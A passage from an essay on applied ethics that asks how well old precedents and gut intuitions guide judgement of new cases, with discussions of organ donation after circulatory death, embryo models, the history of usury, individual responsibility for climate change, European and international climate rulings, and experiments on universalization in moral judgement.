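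The older standard of death, based on circulation, has also begun to give conflicting answers. When a patient's family and doctors have agreed to end life support, surgeons may usually remove organs about five minutes after the heart stops, because it will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it. In a newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then restart blood flow to the organs but not to the brain. This casts doubt on the claim that the patient was dead because her circulation had stopped for good. Surgeons could say instead that she was dead because her brain had no blood, but then they must be certain that none reaches it.

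OPTN (2023), an ethics paper from the US transplant network, raises serious concerns that normothermic regional perfusion may break the dead donor rule. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* tells transplant teams to reduce the risk of unintended blood flow to the brain. New guidelines are meant to protect donors, but *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reports that bioethicists still have troubling questions.

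### Embryos without fertilisation

In many countries, scientists must not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. The British limit comes from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984, six years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. The committee thought human embryos deserved some legal protection, though less than children or adults. It wanted a precise rule to calm public anxiety, and Warnock later remarked that everybody can count to fourteen. The committee chose a point just before the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears about fifteen days after fertilisation and marks the beginning of the individual embryo's development. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins. The limit also fell before the nervous system begins to form, so the embryo could not feel pain.

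In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna in Israel reported that it had grown structures from human stem cells, without egg or sperm, that closely resembled a fourteen-day-old embryo. With no fertilisation, there was no obvious day from which to count. Counting from the start of the experiment would not help much either, because in 2020 researchers in Cambridge had grown simpler models that, after three days, shared some features with embryos of about twenty days, although they lacked the tissues that form a placenta.

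Some of the committee's reasons apply to these models better than others do. The concern about pain applies fully, because a structure that could feel pain would deserve protection however scientists had made it, but it doesn't justify a limit of fourteen days. The argument about individuality applies to a model that forms a primitive streak, but it concerns a stage of development, and some models skip stages. The wish for a precise rule also applies, but the rule would have to be based on something other than a count of days.

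It is much less clear whether the embryo models deserve protection for what they could become. As far as anyone knows, none could develop into a baby. When Chinese scientists transferred monkey embryo models into female monkeys, a few of the females showed signs of early pregnancy, but the signs soon disappeared. The same experiment would be the most direct test of a human model's potential, but nobody can ethically do it.

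British law has a precedent for protecting embryos created without fertilisation. A 1990 law defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and opponents of cloning argued that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos. In 2003 the House of Lords held that it did, because Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos and had not imagined that one could be made without fertilisation. This reading is sensible, but it helps with the new models only if they are live human embryos, which is disputed.

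The International Society for Stem Cell Research used to distinguish models of the whole embryo from models of parts of it. Its 2025 guidelines drop this distinction. Every three-dimensional human embryo model now needs a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The guidelines prohibit transferring a model to a human or animal womb, or growing one to the point where it might be viable, but they do not set a limit in days.

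Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, has treated existing embryo models as outside the law on embryos, so the 14-day limit does not apply to them. Under a voluntary British code from 2024, an oversight committee considers how long each experiment should run. In late 2024 the regulator supported extending the limit for embryos to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. This separate treatment of models may not last, because scientists want models that resemble embryos as closely as possible, and every improvement strengthens the case for treating them as embryos.

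### When the standards change too

In these disputes, people try to apply values they already hold. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra argues that technology can also change the values by which people judge it, which he calls technomoral change. His examples include the contraceptive pill, which became available to American women in 1960. In the following decades, many people in Western countries stopped condemning sex before marriage.

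Part of this may have been a change in the facts rather than in standards. A father might have told his daughter in 1955 not to sleep with her fiancé because she might have a child she could not support. In 1970, with a reliable contraceptive available, he might have applied the same principle and told his younger daughter that it was her own business.

But the pill also made it easier to think of sex as separate from having children. People who came to value sex mainly for what it meant to the couple had less reason to object to sex between two men. The pill did nothing to make sex between men safer or more common, so this looks like a change in standards. The pill was only one cause, since women were also entering paid work and churches were losing influence.

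*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) suggests that such accounts do not fully explain why a new technology is so disruptive, because they leave out moral uncertainty. People find they no longer know what they ought to do, and have to inquire. An unmarried woman in the 1960s might wonder whether she still had a reason to refuse her boyfriend, and her doctor whether he was helping her or corrupting her. A new standard can emerge as people look for answers.

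The paper also discusses early pregnancy tests and brain death, and how the disruption affects some people more than others. A transplant surgeon may regard brain death as a settled definition of death, while a mother whose child is still warm on a ventilator has to decide whether to say goodbye.

This account explains why standards change, but a change need not be an improvement. Uncertainty is unpleasant, and people can escape it by copying their neighbours or accepting whatever a company finds profitable. Suppose most parents in a town think it is wrong to follow a teenager in secret. Then they get phones that show where their children are, and ten years later they think a mother who doesn't check is careless. They may have learned something about safety or just got used to spying.

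One reply is that Swierstra's claim is about how morality changes and does not imply that later standards are better. This is fair, but it leaves open which standard the parents should use. A second reply is that the old standard was also shaped by technology, since parents without such phones had few ways of watching their children and may have come to see not watching them as a virtue. This is a good reason not to treat the old standard as beyond question, but it doesn't show that the new one is better.

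Pragmatist philosophers have a more useful answer. They treat a moral standard as a response to a problem, and ask whether it deals with that problem without creating a worse one. The parents could find out whether tracking has kept anybody safe, and whether their children have stopped telling them things. They would also have to ask the children, who have the most to lose. This inquiry may not settle disagreements about how much privacy an hour's peace of mind is worth. But if a mother can tell her son that tracking once helped her find him after a bicycle accident, she has given him a reason for it, whereas saying only that everybody does it now would not.

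## When the circumstances behind an old judgement change

A change in circumstances is easier to miss when people keep using the same tools than when they get a new one, such as a phone that lets parents track a teenager. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave an example in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A hundred and fifty years earlier, a man on the American plains could kill a bison, cut out the tongue for his dinner and leave the rest. Hardin thought this was not wasteful in any important sense. By 1968 only a few thousand bison were left, and killing one for its tongue would have appalled people. Hardin added that nobody can judge an act from a photograph, since a picture of the hunter does not show the size of the herd.

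The general argument runs as follows.

1. Whether an act is wrong depends partly on facts about the world around it.
2. People who judge an act take many of these facts for granted and do not mention them.
3. The facts can change while the act looks the same.
4. Someone who compares the act with the old case may then see no difference, although there is a relevant one.
5. So a precedent can mislead even a person who applies it carefully.

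One objection is that the second hunter can distinguish the earlier case, because the first hunter killed one of tens of millions of bison and he would be killing one of a few thousand. He can, but only if he knows how many bison there are. He knows to check if he remembers that people excused taking the tongue because there were plenty more bison, but he has no reason to if he remembers only that they took it. Horty's reason model likewise separates the two cases only if somebody lists the shortage as a factor.

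The argument also seems to excuse too much, because something has always changed since the last case. A man who borrowed £200 from his sister in 2019 could truthfully say that the pandemic has changed the world, but she still doesn't have her money back. A change matters only if the reason for the old verdict depended on what has changed, and some verdicts depend on very little that is likely to change. For example, it is hard to think of any shortage or surplus that would make it acceptable to torture a cat for fun.

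The old verdict may also have been wrong from the start. The painter George Catlin was on the upper Missouri in 1832 when Sioux hunters brought 1,400 bison tongues to a trading post and exchanged them for a few gallons of whisky. He deplored the waste, although the herds were still enormous. If he was right, the later shortage only added a reason against a practice that was already wrong.

A harder case falls between Hardin's two dates. In the early 1870s millions of bison remained, but hide hunters were killing them far faster than they could breed. A man who killed one bison for its tongue in 1873 made no noticeable difference to the herd. To judge him, people would have had to consider what thousands of other hunters were doing, and whether that had anything to do with him.

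### Charging for a loan

Unlike people who changed their minds about killing bison, Catholic writers on moneylending had to explain how the new verdict fitted the old one. They did so over several centuries, because they could not easily say that the Church had been mistaken.

In the Middle Ages, usury meant charging anything for a loan, however little. The Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial, and the Council of Vienne in 1311–12 declared it heresy to insist that usury was no sin. Thomas Aquinas argued that a lender who charges for the use of money is like a man who sells wine and then charges again for drinking it. A house is different, because a tenant can live in it and give it back, so the owner may charge rent.

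In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin treat a loan to somebody in distress as the paradigm case behind the ban on usury. Suppose a farmer's harvest fails, and he borrows ten sacks of grain from a neighbour who has plenty to spare. If the neighbour demands twelve sacks back, he is profiting from the farmer's hunger.

As commerce grew, more borrowers were merchants who wanted to buy wool or fit out a ship. Their lenders might otherwise have put the money into a voyage of their own. Theologians already allowed a lender to recover a loss that the loan had caused him, as when he had to borrow elsewhere to repair his own roof. They called this compensation *interesse*, the source of the word "interest". They were slower to let him charge for a profit he had given up. Aquinas rejected this charge because the lender does not yet have the profit and may never get it, but by the sixteenth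 century many writers accepted it. Some also allowed a charge for the risk that the borrower would never repay.

The triple contract was a more ingenious device. Suppose Ulrich puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business as a partner and expects a profit of about 120 florins a year, though he may lose everything. In a second contract, he gives up 50 florins of the expected profit in return for the merchant insuring his 1,000 florins. In a third, he exchanges the remaining, uncertain 70 florins for a guaranteed 50. Ulrich will now get his money back with 5 per cent a year, whatever happens to the business. Each contract was lawful on its own, and he could have made them with three different people. The theologian Johann Eck defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, with support from the Fugger banking family. Pope Sixtus V condemned such contracts in 1586, but many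 theologians read his decree narrowly and the practice continued.

Whether Ulrich has found a loophole depends on why usury was wrong. If it was wrong because it exploited people in need, he has done nothing wrong, since the merchant isn't hungry and hopes to make more than he pays. If it was wrong because money cannot earn anything by being lent, Ulrich is still a usurer, despite the three contracts.

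The Church never quite chose between these reasons. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV repeated that a lender may not charge for the loan itself, but allowed that the lender might have separate grounds for charging. In the 1830s Rome told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate. The 1917 code of canon law nominally kept the old ban, but the same canon permitted the legal rate unless it was clearly excessive.

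John Noonan, the leading historian of the subject, concluded in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957) that the basic teaching on usury had survived. He held that profit on a loan without a just ground was still a sin, and that only opinions about what counted as a just ground had changed. In *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), however, he wrote that the moral teaching itself had changed, because for centuries even hoping for profit from a loan had been a mortal sin.

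Much of the history fits the first description. If a lender may charge only what the loan costs him, the farmer's neighbour may not charge anything, but a banker in sixteenth-century Antwerp may charge a good deal because he has other uses for his money. If only the facts had changed, a woman who keeps 100 florins in a chest and would never have invested them still could not charge for lending them. Yet by the 1830s confessors were not expected to ask whether a lender would have invested the money. One can reply that in a commercial society even the woman with the chest could have invested her florins, so she always gives something up by lending them.

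But that reply does not rescue Aquinas's argument about the wine, which applied to rich borrowers as well as poor ones and did not depend on whether the lender had other uses for his money. Here people gave up the principle itself, though new facts about commerce helped to make it look implausible. They kept the principle against exploiting somebody's need, under which the neighbour who demands twelve sacks is still in the wrong. Someone in 1300 who had to judge a loan to a merchant could not have known which of the two principles would last, though it is easy to say afterwards that the second was the real one all along.

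### From a stolen bicycle to a warming climate

Lenders were usually eager to point out that commerce had given them a new reason to charge interest. People who burn fuel have less incentive to notice that their circumstances have changed. For most of history, a man who lit a fire only had to think about sparks and smoke, because nobody's fire could affect the whole atmosphere. A person who drives a car today is much like the man who took one bison tongue in 1873. Her drive makes no noticeable difference, but billions of people are doing similar things.

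The philosopher Dale Jamieson doubts that familiar moral cases prepare people to judge her. In an essay in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (Jamieson and Glantz, 2006), he describes a paradigm moral problem as one where an individual intentionally harms another, both people and the harm are clearly identifiable, and everything happens close together in time and space. He then changes a simple theft step by step.

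| Case | What happens | What ordinary responsibility loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jack steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing |
| 2 | Jack and some strangers, acting independently, each take one part of Jill's bicycle until it is gone | One person who did all the harm |
| 3 | Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's | One victim who bears all the harm |
| 4 | Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, and as a result Jill loses hers on another continent | Nearness in space, and apparently the intention to harm |
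| 5 | Jack uses up materials needed to make bicycles, so Jill cannot have one many centuries later | Nearness in time |
| 6 | Jack and many people he does not know start a chain of events that prevents many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles | All of these at once |

Jamieson thinks the later cases look less clearly moral than the theft. Some people still see a moral problem in the last one, because people have harmed others, but it is hard to say who harmed whom. He thinks climate change has much the same structure, though its harms are far worse than the lack of a bicycle, and that this structure helps explain why many people do not treat it as morally urgent. In a note to a later article, he acknowledges that he is assuming people feel less urgency as a problem moves away from the paradigm, and that somebody should investigate whether they do. Kingston,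 in *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem*, also doubts that factual disagreements best explain why people differ so much about the urgency of climate change.

The series also changes whether Jack steals, which Jamieson's list leaves out. In the first three cases he takes what isn't his, and he would be a thief even if he took only the bell. In the fourth he just buys a bicycle. This seems to matter more than distance, because few people would hesitate to blame Jack if he paid somebody on another continent to steal Jill's bicycle. So the precedent of theft stops helping, rather than just getting weaker, once Jack does something that, like driving, is normally allowed and can be wrong only because of its effects.

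The effects of climate change are unusually hard to trace. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, points out that starting a car or turning up a thermostat has a much wider reach than walking or building a fire, which recalls Jonas's point about technology. The effects also last. If all carbon dioxide emissions stopped when the concentration reached 450 parts per million, the planet would still be warmer in the year 3000 than before industrialisation, and the sea would still be rising. As in Parfit's argument about energy decisions, many of the victims would not otherwise have existed. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, quotes Jamieson's 1992 claim that the usual paradigm of responsibility "collapses" when people apply it to global environmental problems.

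Parfit had offered a historical explanation in *Reasons and Persons*. Until the twentieth century, he wrote, most people lived in small communities where each person could affect only a few others. In such a community, if nobody had an obvious reason to resent you, you had probably done no great harm. Today a person can have tiny effects on millions of people, none of whom will notice her in particular. On this account, the conditions that shaped how people think about harm have changed.

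Parfit's explanation is plausible but a little too simple. English villages with common pastures often limited how many cows each household could graze there, although one extra cow would hardly have harmed anybody. People in small communities therefore had some precedents for wrongs that consist of many small contributions, though in these cases they could see the pasture and knew who owned the cows.

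Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In an example Jamieson discusses, each of a thousand torturers turns a knob that increases a victim's electric shock by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause terrible pain, and it would be absurd to excuse them all. Jamieson agrees that people already reason somewhat like this when they criticise neighbours who won't help with a volunteer fire department. But he thinks the intuition applies mainly to small groups that see themselves as acting together, and to whole nations only in emergencies such as wars. He also rejects the torturers as a model for emissions, because their shocks add up, whereas emissions act through feedbacks and thresholds in the climate.

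### What a Sunday drive does

Other philosophers see no need to revise ordinary principles but disagree about what those principles imply. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Sinnott-Armstrong tests a series of moral principles on the case of driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He finds no defensible one that obliges individuals to reduce their emissions.

In discussing harm, Sinnott-Armstrong compares the Sunday driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river because he does not want to carry it. Torrential rain has already filled the river, which will soon flood a town downstream. Sinnott-Armstrong says this person does not cause the flood. He allows that people can cause harm even when it would have happened without them. If it takes three people to push an occupied car off a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in helps to cause the death. But the sixth means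 to harm the passenger and is doing something unusual, while the Sunday driver means no harm and is doing something many people do.

It is odd to give so much weight to what is usual. If nearly everyone else gave up petrol cars, her drive would become unusual, and she might then count as a cause of harm, even though her car would emit the same amount of exhaust and the atmosphere would be in less danger. Whether an act is unusual may help explain whom people blame, but it does not seem to change the act's effects.

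Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks people should press governments to act on climate change, and that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong later defended the claim in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), limiting it to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas. They reject the objections that such a drive shows a vice, contributes to harm, has negative expected value or exceeds the driver's fair share.

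Jamieson points out that one vote or one letter to a politician is hardly more likely to make a difference than one drive. If the driver is excused because her effect is so small, a neighbour who never votes seems to be excused too. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that people have a duty to take part in politics whatever difference they make, but then he would need to explain why they have no similar duty to avoid waste. This is a serious problem for his position, because he thinks people should campaign instead of giving up their drives.

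The philosophers John Nolt and John Broome think people have called individual emissions negligible without working out the harm. Nolt's calculation is simple. According to Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, he estimates that an average American produces one two-billionth of the emissions responsible for climate change. If climate change causes suffering or death for two billion people over the next thousand years, an equal share of the harm is

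(1 / 2,000,000,000) × 2,000,000,000 = 1.

Nolt holds the average American responsible for the suffering or death of one person. Kawall objects that a tiny share of responsibility for two billion victims is not equivalent to full responsibility for one, and is less bad. He has a point, since the American has not singled anybody out, and no victim can say she did this to him. But if everybody's share counts for much less than one victim, it is hard to explain who is responsible for the rest of the two billion. Nolt's figure is also hard to use in practice, because it is an average based on a rough guess at the total, and an American deciding whether to emit less needs to know how much harm her own emissions add.

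Later estimates address this more directly. *How much harm does each of us do?* (Broome, 2021) uses economists' statistical work on deaths from climate change to estimate how much an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives. His estimate depends heavily on what everyone else does, and he calls it very tentative. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* reports an estimate from *Nature Communications* that every additional 4,434 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes, will cause one death.

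| Estimate | Harm from an average American's emissions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt, as reported by Kawall | Suffering or death of one person | Two billion victims over a thousand years, with responsibility in proportion to emissions |
| IFLScience | 0.29 of a death | Deaths over the next century, with emissions continuing at about their 2020 level |
| Broome, weak response | Six or seven years of life lost | The world does very little about climate change |
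| Broome, moderately strong response | About half a year of life lost | The world does a fair amount |

A forty-mile drive in a car that does twenty miles to the gallon uses two gallons and emits about 18 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If an average American emits about 1,270 tons in a lifetime, as the *Nature Communications* figures imply, and Broome's estimates cover a lifetime, the drive takes roughly four to fifty minutes of life from other people. This is a small harm, but a lot to take from somebody for an hour's fun. It is also an average, and no particular person will die fifty minutes early because of this drive.

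In *Against Denialism*, Broome argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. An act's expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. According to Bakshi's (2023) reconstruction of the argument in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, the atmosphere is so unstable that one Sunday drive will completely change the world's weather within a few decades. Typhoons will form at different times and places, killing some people who would have lived and sparing others who would have died. The driver cannot know whether the result will be good or bad, but because emissions do harm on average, she should expect hers to do harm. Broome adds that if each person's emissions did no harm, everybody's emissions together would do none, because "only zeros add up to zero".

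This is a good answer to the comparison with the river. The person who pours in a quart of water assumes the flood will be the same without it. If the weather is as unstable as Broome thinks, the driver cannot make a similar assumption.

Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also condemn breathing. A person exhales about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day and could skip an occasional breath without noticing. Scientists usually explain that breathing is harmless because the carbon came from plants that had recently taken it out of the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this explanation because Broome looks only at expected harm. But expected harm depends on how much carbon people add to the atmosphere overall, and breathing adds almost none, while burning petrol adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years. Bakshi also objects that staying at home changes the weather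 too, so by the same reasoning it does harm. This objection seems to overlook that only driving adds to warming, even though both choices affect the weather unpredictably.

A stronger objection is that people are often allowed to put others at some risk for fun. The United States has slightly more than one road death per hundred million miles driven, or about one per two million forty-mile trips. Most people know that a pleasure drive could kill somebody and still think it permissible. On the *Nature Communications* figures, the expected number of deaths from the emissions of such a drive is about one in 250,000, roughly eight times as high. The precedent of ordinary road risk therefore permits some danger, but not necessarily this much. Drivers also share the risk of a crash with the people around them, while many of those who will suffer from climate change have never driven. Broome seems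 to be right that the ordinary principle against harm applies to the Sunday drive, but people still have to decide how much risk to others is acceptable for a pleasure drive.

### Two courts

Governments can also argue that their contribution is too small to matter, and the European Court of Human Rights had to consider this excuse in 2024. Its earlier environmental cases resembled the theft of Jill's bicycle. In 1994, for example, it upheld the complaint of Gregoria López Ostra, a Spanish woman who lived twelve metres from a plant that treated tannery waste and gave off fumes. Everybody knew where the fumes came from and whom they affected.

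In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, although heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. The Court observed that greenhouse gases come from countless sources and cause harm through a long and complicated causal chain, so it could not simply transfer its earlier environmental case law to climate change. It said it would develop a "more appropriate and tailored approach". It still applied the right on which López Ostra had relied, the right to respect for private and family life, and held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated it, partly because the government had not worked out how much greenhouse gas the country could still emit.

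Switzerland produces only about a thousandth of the world's emissions. The Court held that each state is still responsible for its own share, and that the women did not have to prove that stronger Swiss action would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing it. This reasoning resembles Broome's reply to the Sunday driver, though a government can also change what millions of drivers do.

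The lack of an identifiable victim was harder to deal with. The Court rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough to set them apart from everyone else. But it allowed the association to bring the case on behalf of its members. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, agreed that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association properly. But he thought the majority had gone further and created a new right and a new way to claim it, without support in the European Convention on Human Rights or the Court's earlier decisions. He also feared that litigation would take up time that governments should spend on reducing emissions.

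The majority's own reasoning gives Eicke's criticism some force. By stressing how much climate change differed from earlier cases, the judges weakened those cases as a justification for the result. But the distance from López Ostra's door to the plant mattered only because it showed that the plant was damaging her life at home, and extreme heat can do that too. This is a good reason to think that Switzerland owed the women protection. Eicke may still have been right about whether judges should decide how much protection it owed.

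The International Court of Justice relied more directly on old principles in a unanimous, non-binding advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. States have long had a duty not to let activities on their territory cause significant environmental harm elsewhere. In a well-known early case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, had damaged farms across the border in the United States. The International Court held that the duty to prevent such harm also covers the climate, and that a state must do what it reasonably can to meet it. The court said that linking a state's conduct to damage is harder for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible. A state that sues for compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful conduct and its loss.

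The two courts disagreed less than it may seem. The European judges asked whether they could reuse detailed rules about nearby sources of pollution, while the International Court applied a much more general duty of care. A general duty is easier to extend to a new case, but it leaves more to decide in that case. The International Court did not determine how much any particular state must reduce its emissions, or whether any state had broken the law.

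The European Court soon had to extend its new approach. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025, campaigners complained that Norway had granted licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea without properly assessing the effect on the climate. *KlimaSeniorinnen* had mainly concerned what a country does about its own emissions, but people in other countries would burn much of Norway's oil and gas. The Court held that a state must assess the emissions from that burning too before it allows production. It found no violation, because Norway still had to assess them before anyone could extract the oil.

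## How well people judge cases unlike any they know

The European judges had months to think about climate change, and lawyers on both sides found earlier decisions and argued about how far each one applied. Most people who face a new moral question have only an immediate sense of what is right, some ability to reason, and whatever earlier cases come to mind.

### Trusting a gut reaction

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, warns against relying on gut reactions to new cases. He compares the mind to a camera. Gut reactions are its automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough. Conscious reasoning is its manual mode, which is slower but can handle unusual conditions.

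1. Automatic moral responses are reliable only where trial and error has shaped them, whether genetic, cultural or personal.
2. An unfamiliar problem is one with which people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience.
3. So nothing has fitted their automatic responses to such a problem.
4. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if those responses were reliable there.
5. So people should rely less on automatic responses to unfamiliar problems, and more on conscious reasoning.

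Examples from outside morality illustrate the first premise. Most people recoil from the smell of rotten meat, and a cyclist who once skidded on wet leaves brakes for them before she has time to think. But the first time she drives a lorry, she shouldn't trust her feeling for when to brake. The ventilated patient is a moral example. A warm body with a pulse feels alive to the family at the bedside, and before ventilators that feeling was hardly ever wrong. On Greene's view, it should now count for less.

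Trial and error may be necessary for a reliable response, but it isn't enough. Long experience in a slaveholding town, for example, could teach people to feel indignant when a slave ran away.

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Peter Railton (2014) objects to the comparison with automatic settings. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly. If so, it may cope with new cases better than Greene expects. Suppose a nurse has spent years with confused elderly patients. A colleague gives one of them a robot seal to stroke, so that he will stop asking for his wife, and the nurse feels at once that something is wrong. Although she has never seen such a toy, her reaction may draw on the many times she has seen people distract a patient instead of answering him.

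Greene (2017) replies that we should still expect learned intuitions to fail often in disputed cases, because good learning needs representative experience and good training. People on opposite sides of a public controversy have usually learned from families and friends who agree with them. The nurse sees whether her patients are calm or distressed, so she has had chances to find out that she was wrong. Someone who drives for fun on Sundays never sees what her exhaust does, so after hundreds of pleasant drives she has learned only that driving feels harmless. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, another reply to Railton, argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition have to give a reason for trusting it, even if sophisticated learning produced it.

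A different objection is that conscious reasoning also starts from intuitions. Someone who works out how many lives a policy would save already assumes that each life matters, and she probably didn't reach that assumption by calculation. Greene can answer that she should start from intuitions about familiar matters, such as that pain is bad, and reason from them to the unfamiliar case. But this is close to arguing from precedent. The father in Swartwood's dialogue also reasoned from a verdict he was sure of to a doubtful one. Reasoning can go wrong in new cases too, and people who are good at it can often reach the conclusion that suits them. Some theologians thought Ulrich had done this with his three contracts.

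The most damaging objection, I would have thought, concerns the word "unfamiliar".

Under the definition, a problem is unfamiliar if people's experience of it is "inadequate", but it is unclear what the experience must be adequate for. If any new feature makes experience inadequate, the third premise is false, because a response to the old features may still be right. For example, a grandmother who learns that a machine imitated her grandson's voice rightly feels betrayed, even though the machine is new. If experience is inadequate only when it leaves the response unreliable, the premise holds, but people can't tell whether the principle applies until they know whether their response is reliable.

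In lecture slides on moral psychology, Stephen Butterfill argues that people's quick expectations about moving objects follow rough principles, which give correct predictions even in some unfamiliar cases, such as cartoons or displays made up only of moving points of light. Moral intuitions might also follow principles that hold in some new cases. If so, Greene's argument gives people a reason to ask what conditions produced a feeling and whether they still hold, but not a general reason to distrust intuitions about new problems.

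Greene also thinks the argument favours consequentialism, roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best results, because he links conscious reasoning with weighing consequences. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to replicate a study by Greene's group that had supported this link. In one, people who first saw puzzles designed to prompt reflection did not give stronger utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. The five steps above do not depend on this link.

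### A new fishing hook

People can also reason about a new case without starting from an old one. One way is to ask what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same, which Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. The answer depends on how many people would want to do it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but everybody is already free to become one and few people want to.

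In the main experiment, about 600 people recruited online read a story, usually about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. A new hook lets anyone who uses it catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use the hook, no harm will follow, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and no rule forbids using it. He knows from speaking to all the others that none of them will use it.

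Some participants read that the nineteen others did not want the hook because they had enough fish. The rest read that all nineteen wanted it but had decided not to use it because they were worried about the fish. John's hook does no damage in either version, but 76 per cent of those who read the first thought it acceptable for him to use it, and only 44 per cent of those who read the second.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. So in another experiment the others always fished traditionally out of personal commitment, and Levine and colleagues varied only whether heavy use of the hook would destroy the fish. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil. Widespread use of the oil would ruin the fishermen but not him, so participants who cared only about the effect on John had no reason to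 object.

| What varied | Thought John's act acceptable when it would be harmless if everyone interested joined in | Thought it acceptable when that would be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| How many others wanted the hook | 76% | 44% |
| Whether heavy use of the hook would destroy the fish | 93% | 51% |
| How many others wanted the motor oil | 71% | 42% |

Levine and colleagues express the idea in a formula:

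P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here U(0) is how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and U(nᵢ) is how well they go if all nᵢ interested people use it. The number τ measures how strongly the difference U(0) − U(nᵢ) affects the judgement, and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. When things would go worse if everyone interested used the hook than if nobody did, the difference is positive and the predicted chance of approval falls.

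To test the formula, Levine and colleagues repeatedly asked 350 people whether the hook was acceptable, changing the number of interested people each time. Fifty-five per cent always found it acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would begin to suffer. The researchers fitted the formula only to this last group, and it matched their answers closely. The score on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, fell from 621 to 609 when the researchers replaced their own assumptions about U with other participants' ratings of how things would go.

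They also told 191 children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to approve if nobody else wanted one, but the effect was weak. Of the children who judged both versions, 79 per cent gave the same answer to both, 14 per cent changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6 per cent changed it in the opposite direction.

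So some people reason this way, but probably only a minority in cases like these. The figures also leave out many participants who failed questions checking that they understood and accepted the story, including 394 of the 1,000 recruited for the main experiment and half of the 700 recruited to test the formula.

Participants could have had precedents to draw on even though the story contained no rule. Most had presumably heard of overfishing, and a parent may well have asked them what would happen if everybody picked the flowers in the park. Levine and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide which rule to universalise. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule could be that anybody may use it, that anybody called John may, or that anybody may on 17 July. Choosing sensibly among these takes the same sense of relevance as comparing two cases.

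In the fishing story, participants learned exactly what would happen if many people used the hook. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could work out such consequences for themselves. Forty-nine participants watched eight computer-game characters queue for water in 39 layouts. In each layout, one character left the queue and went straight for the water. The researchers simulated what would happen if all eight did the same.

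The average judgements depended on this imaginary result as well as on what the queue-jumper actually did to the others. The predictions of a statistical model using both correlated with the judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without the imaginary result. In one layout, the queue-jumper made the group as a whole better off, yet participants still condemned him, apparently because the narrow path would have jammed if everyone had followed. Participants were deciding when to break a familiar rule, which is not quite the same as judging a case that no familiar rule covers.

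People sometimes also judge a case by asking what the others involved would agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes experiments with a case few participants can have met before, in which a stranger offers somebody a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without the neighbour's permission. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money if it was enough to compensate the neighbour.

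Levine and colleagues found results similar to those from the fishing story when they used stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. However, independent replications are hard to find, and much of the later work comes from the same circle of researchers. Le Pargneux, who has worked with one of them, says research on this kind of moral thinking is still at an early stage and asks how much such thinking varies between cultures.

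### The general and the tumour

Someone who wants to use a precedent has to think of one first. The best-known experiments on this use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

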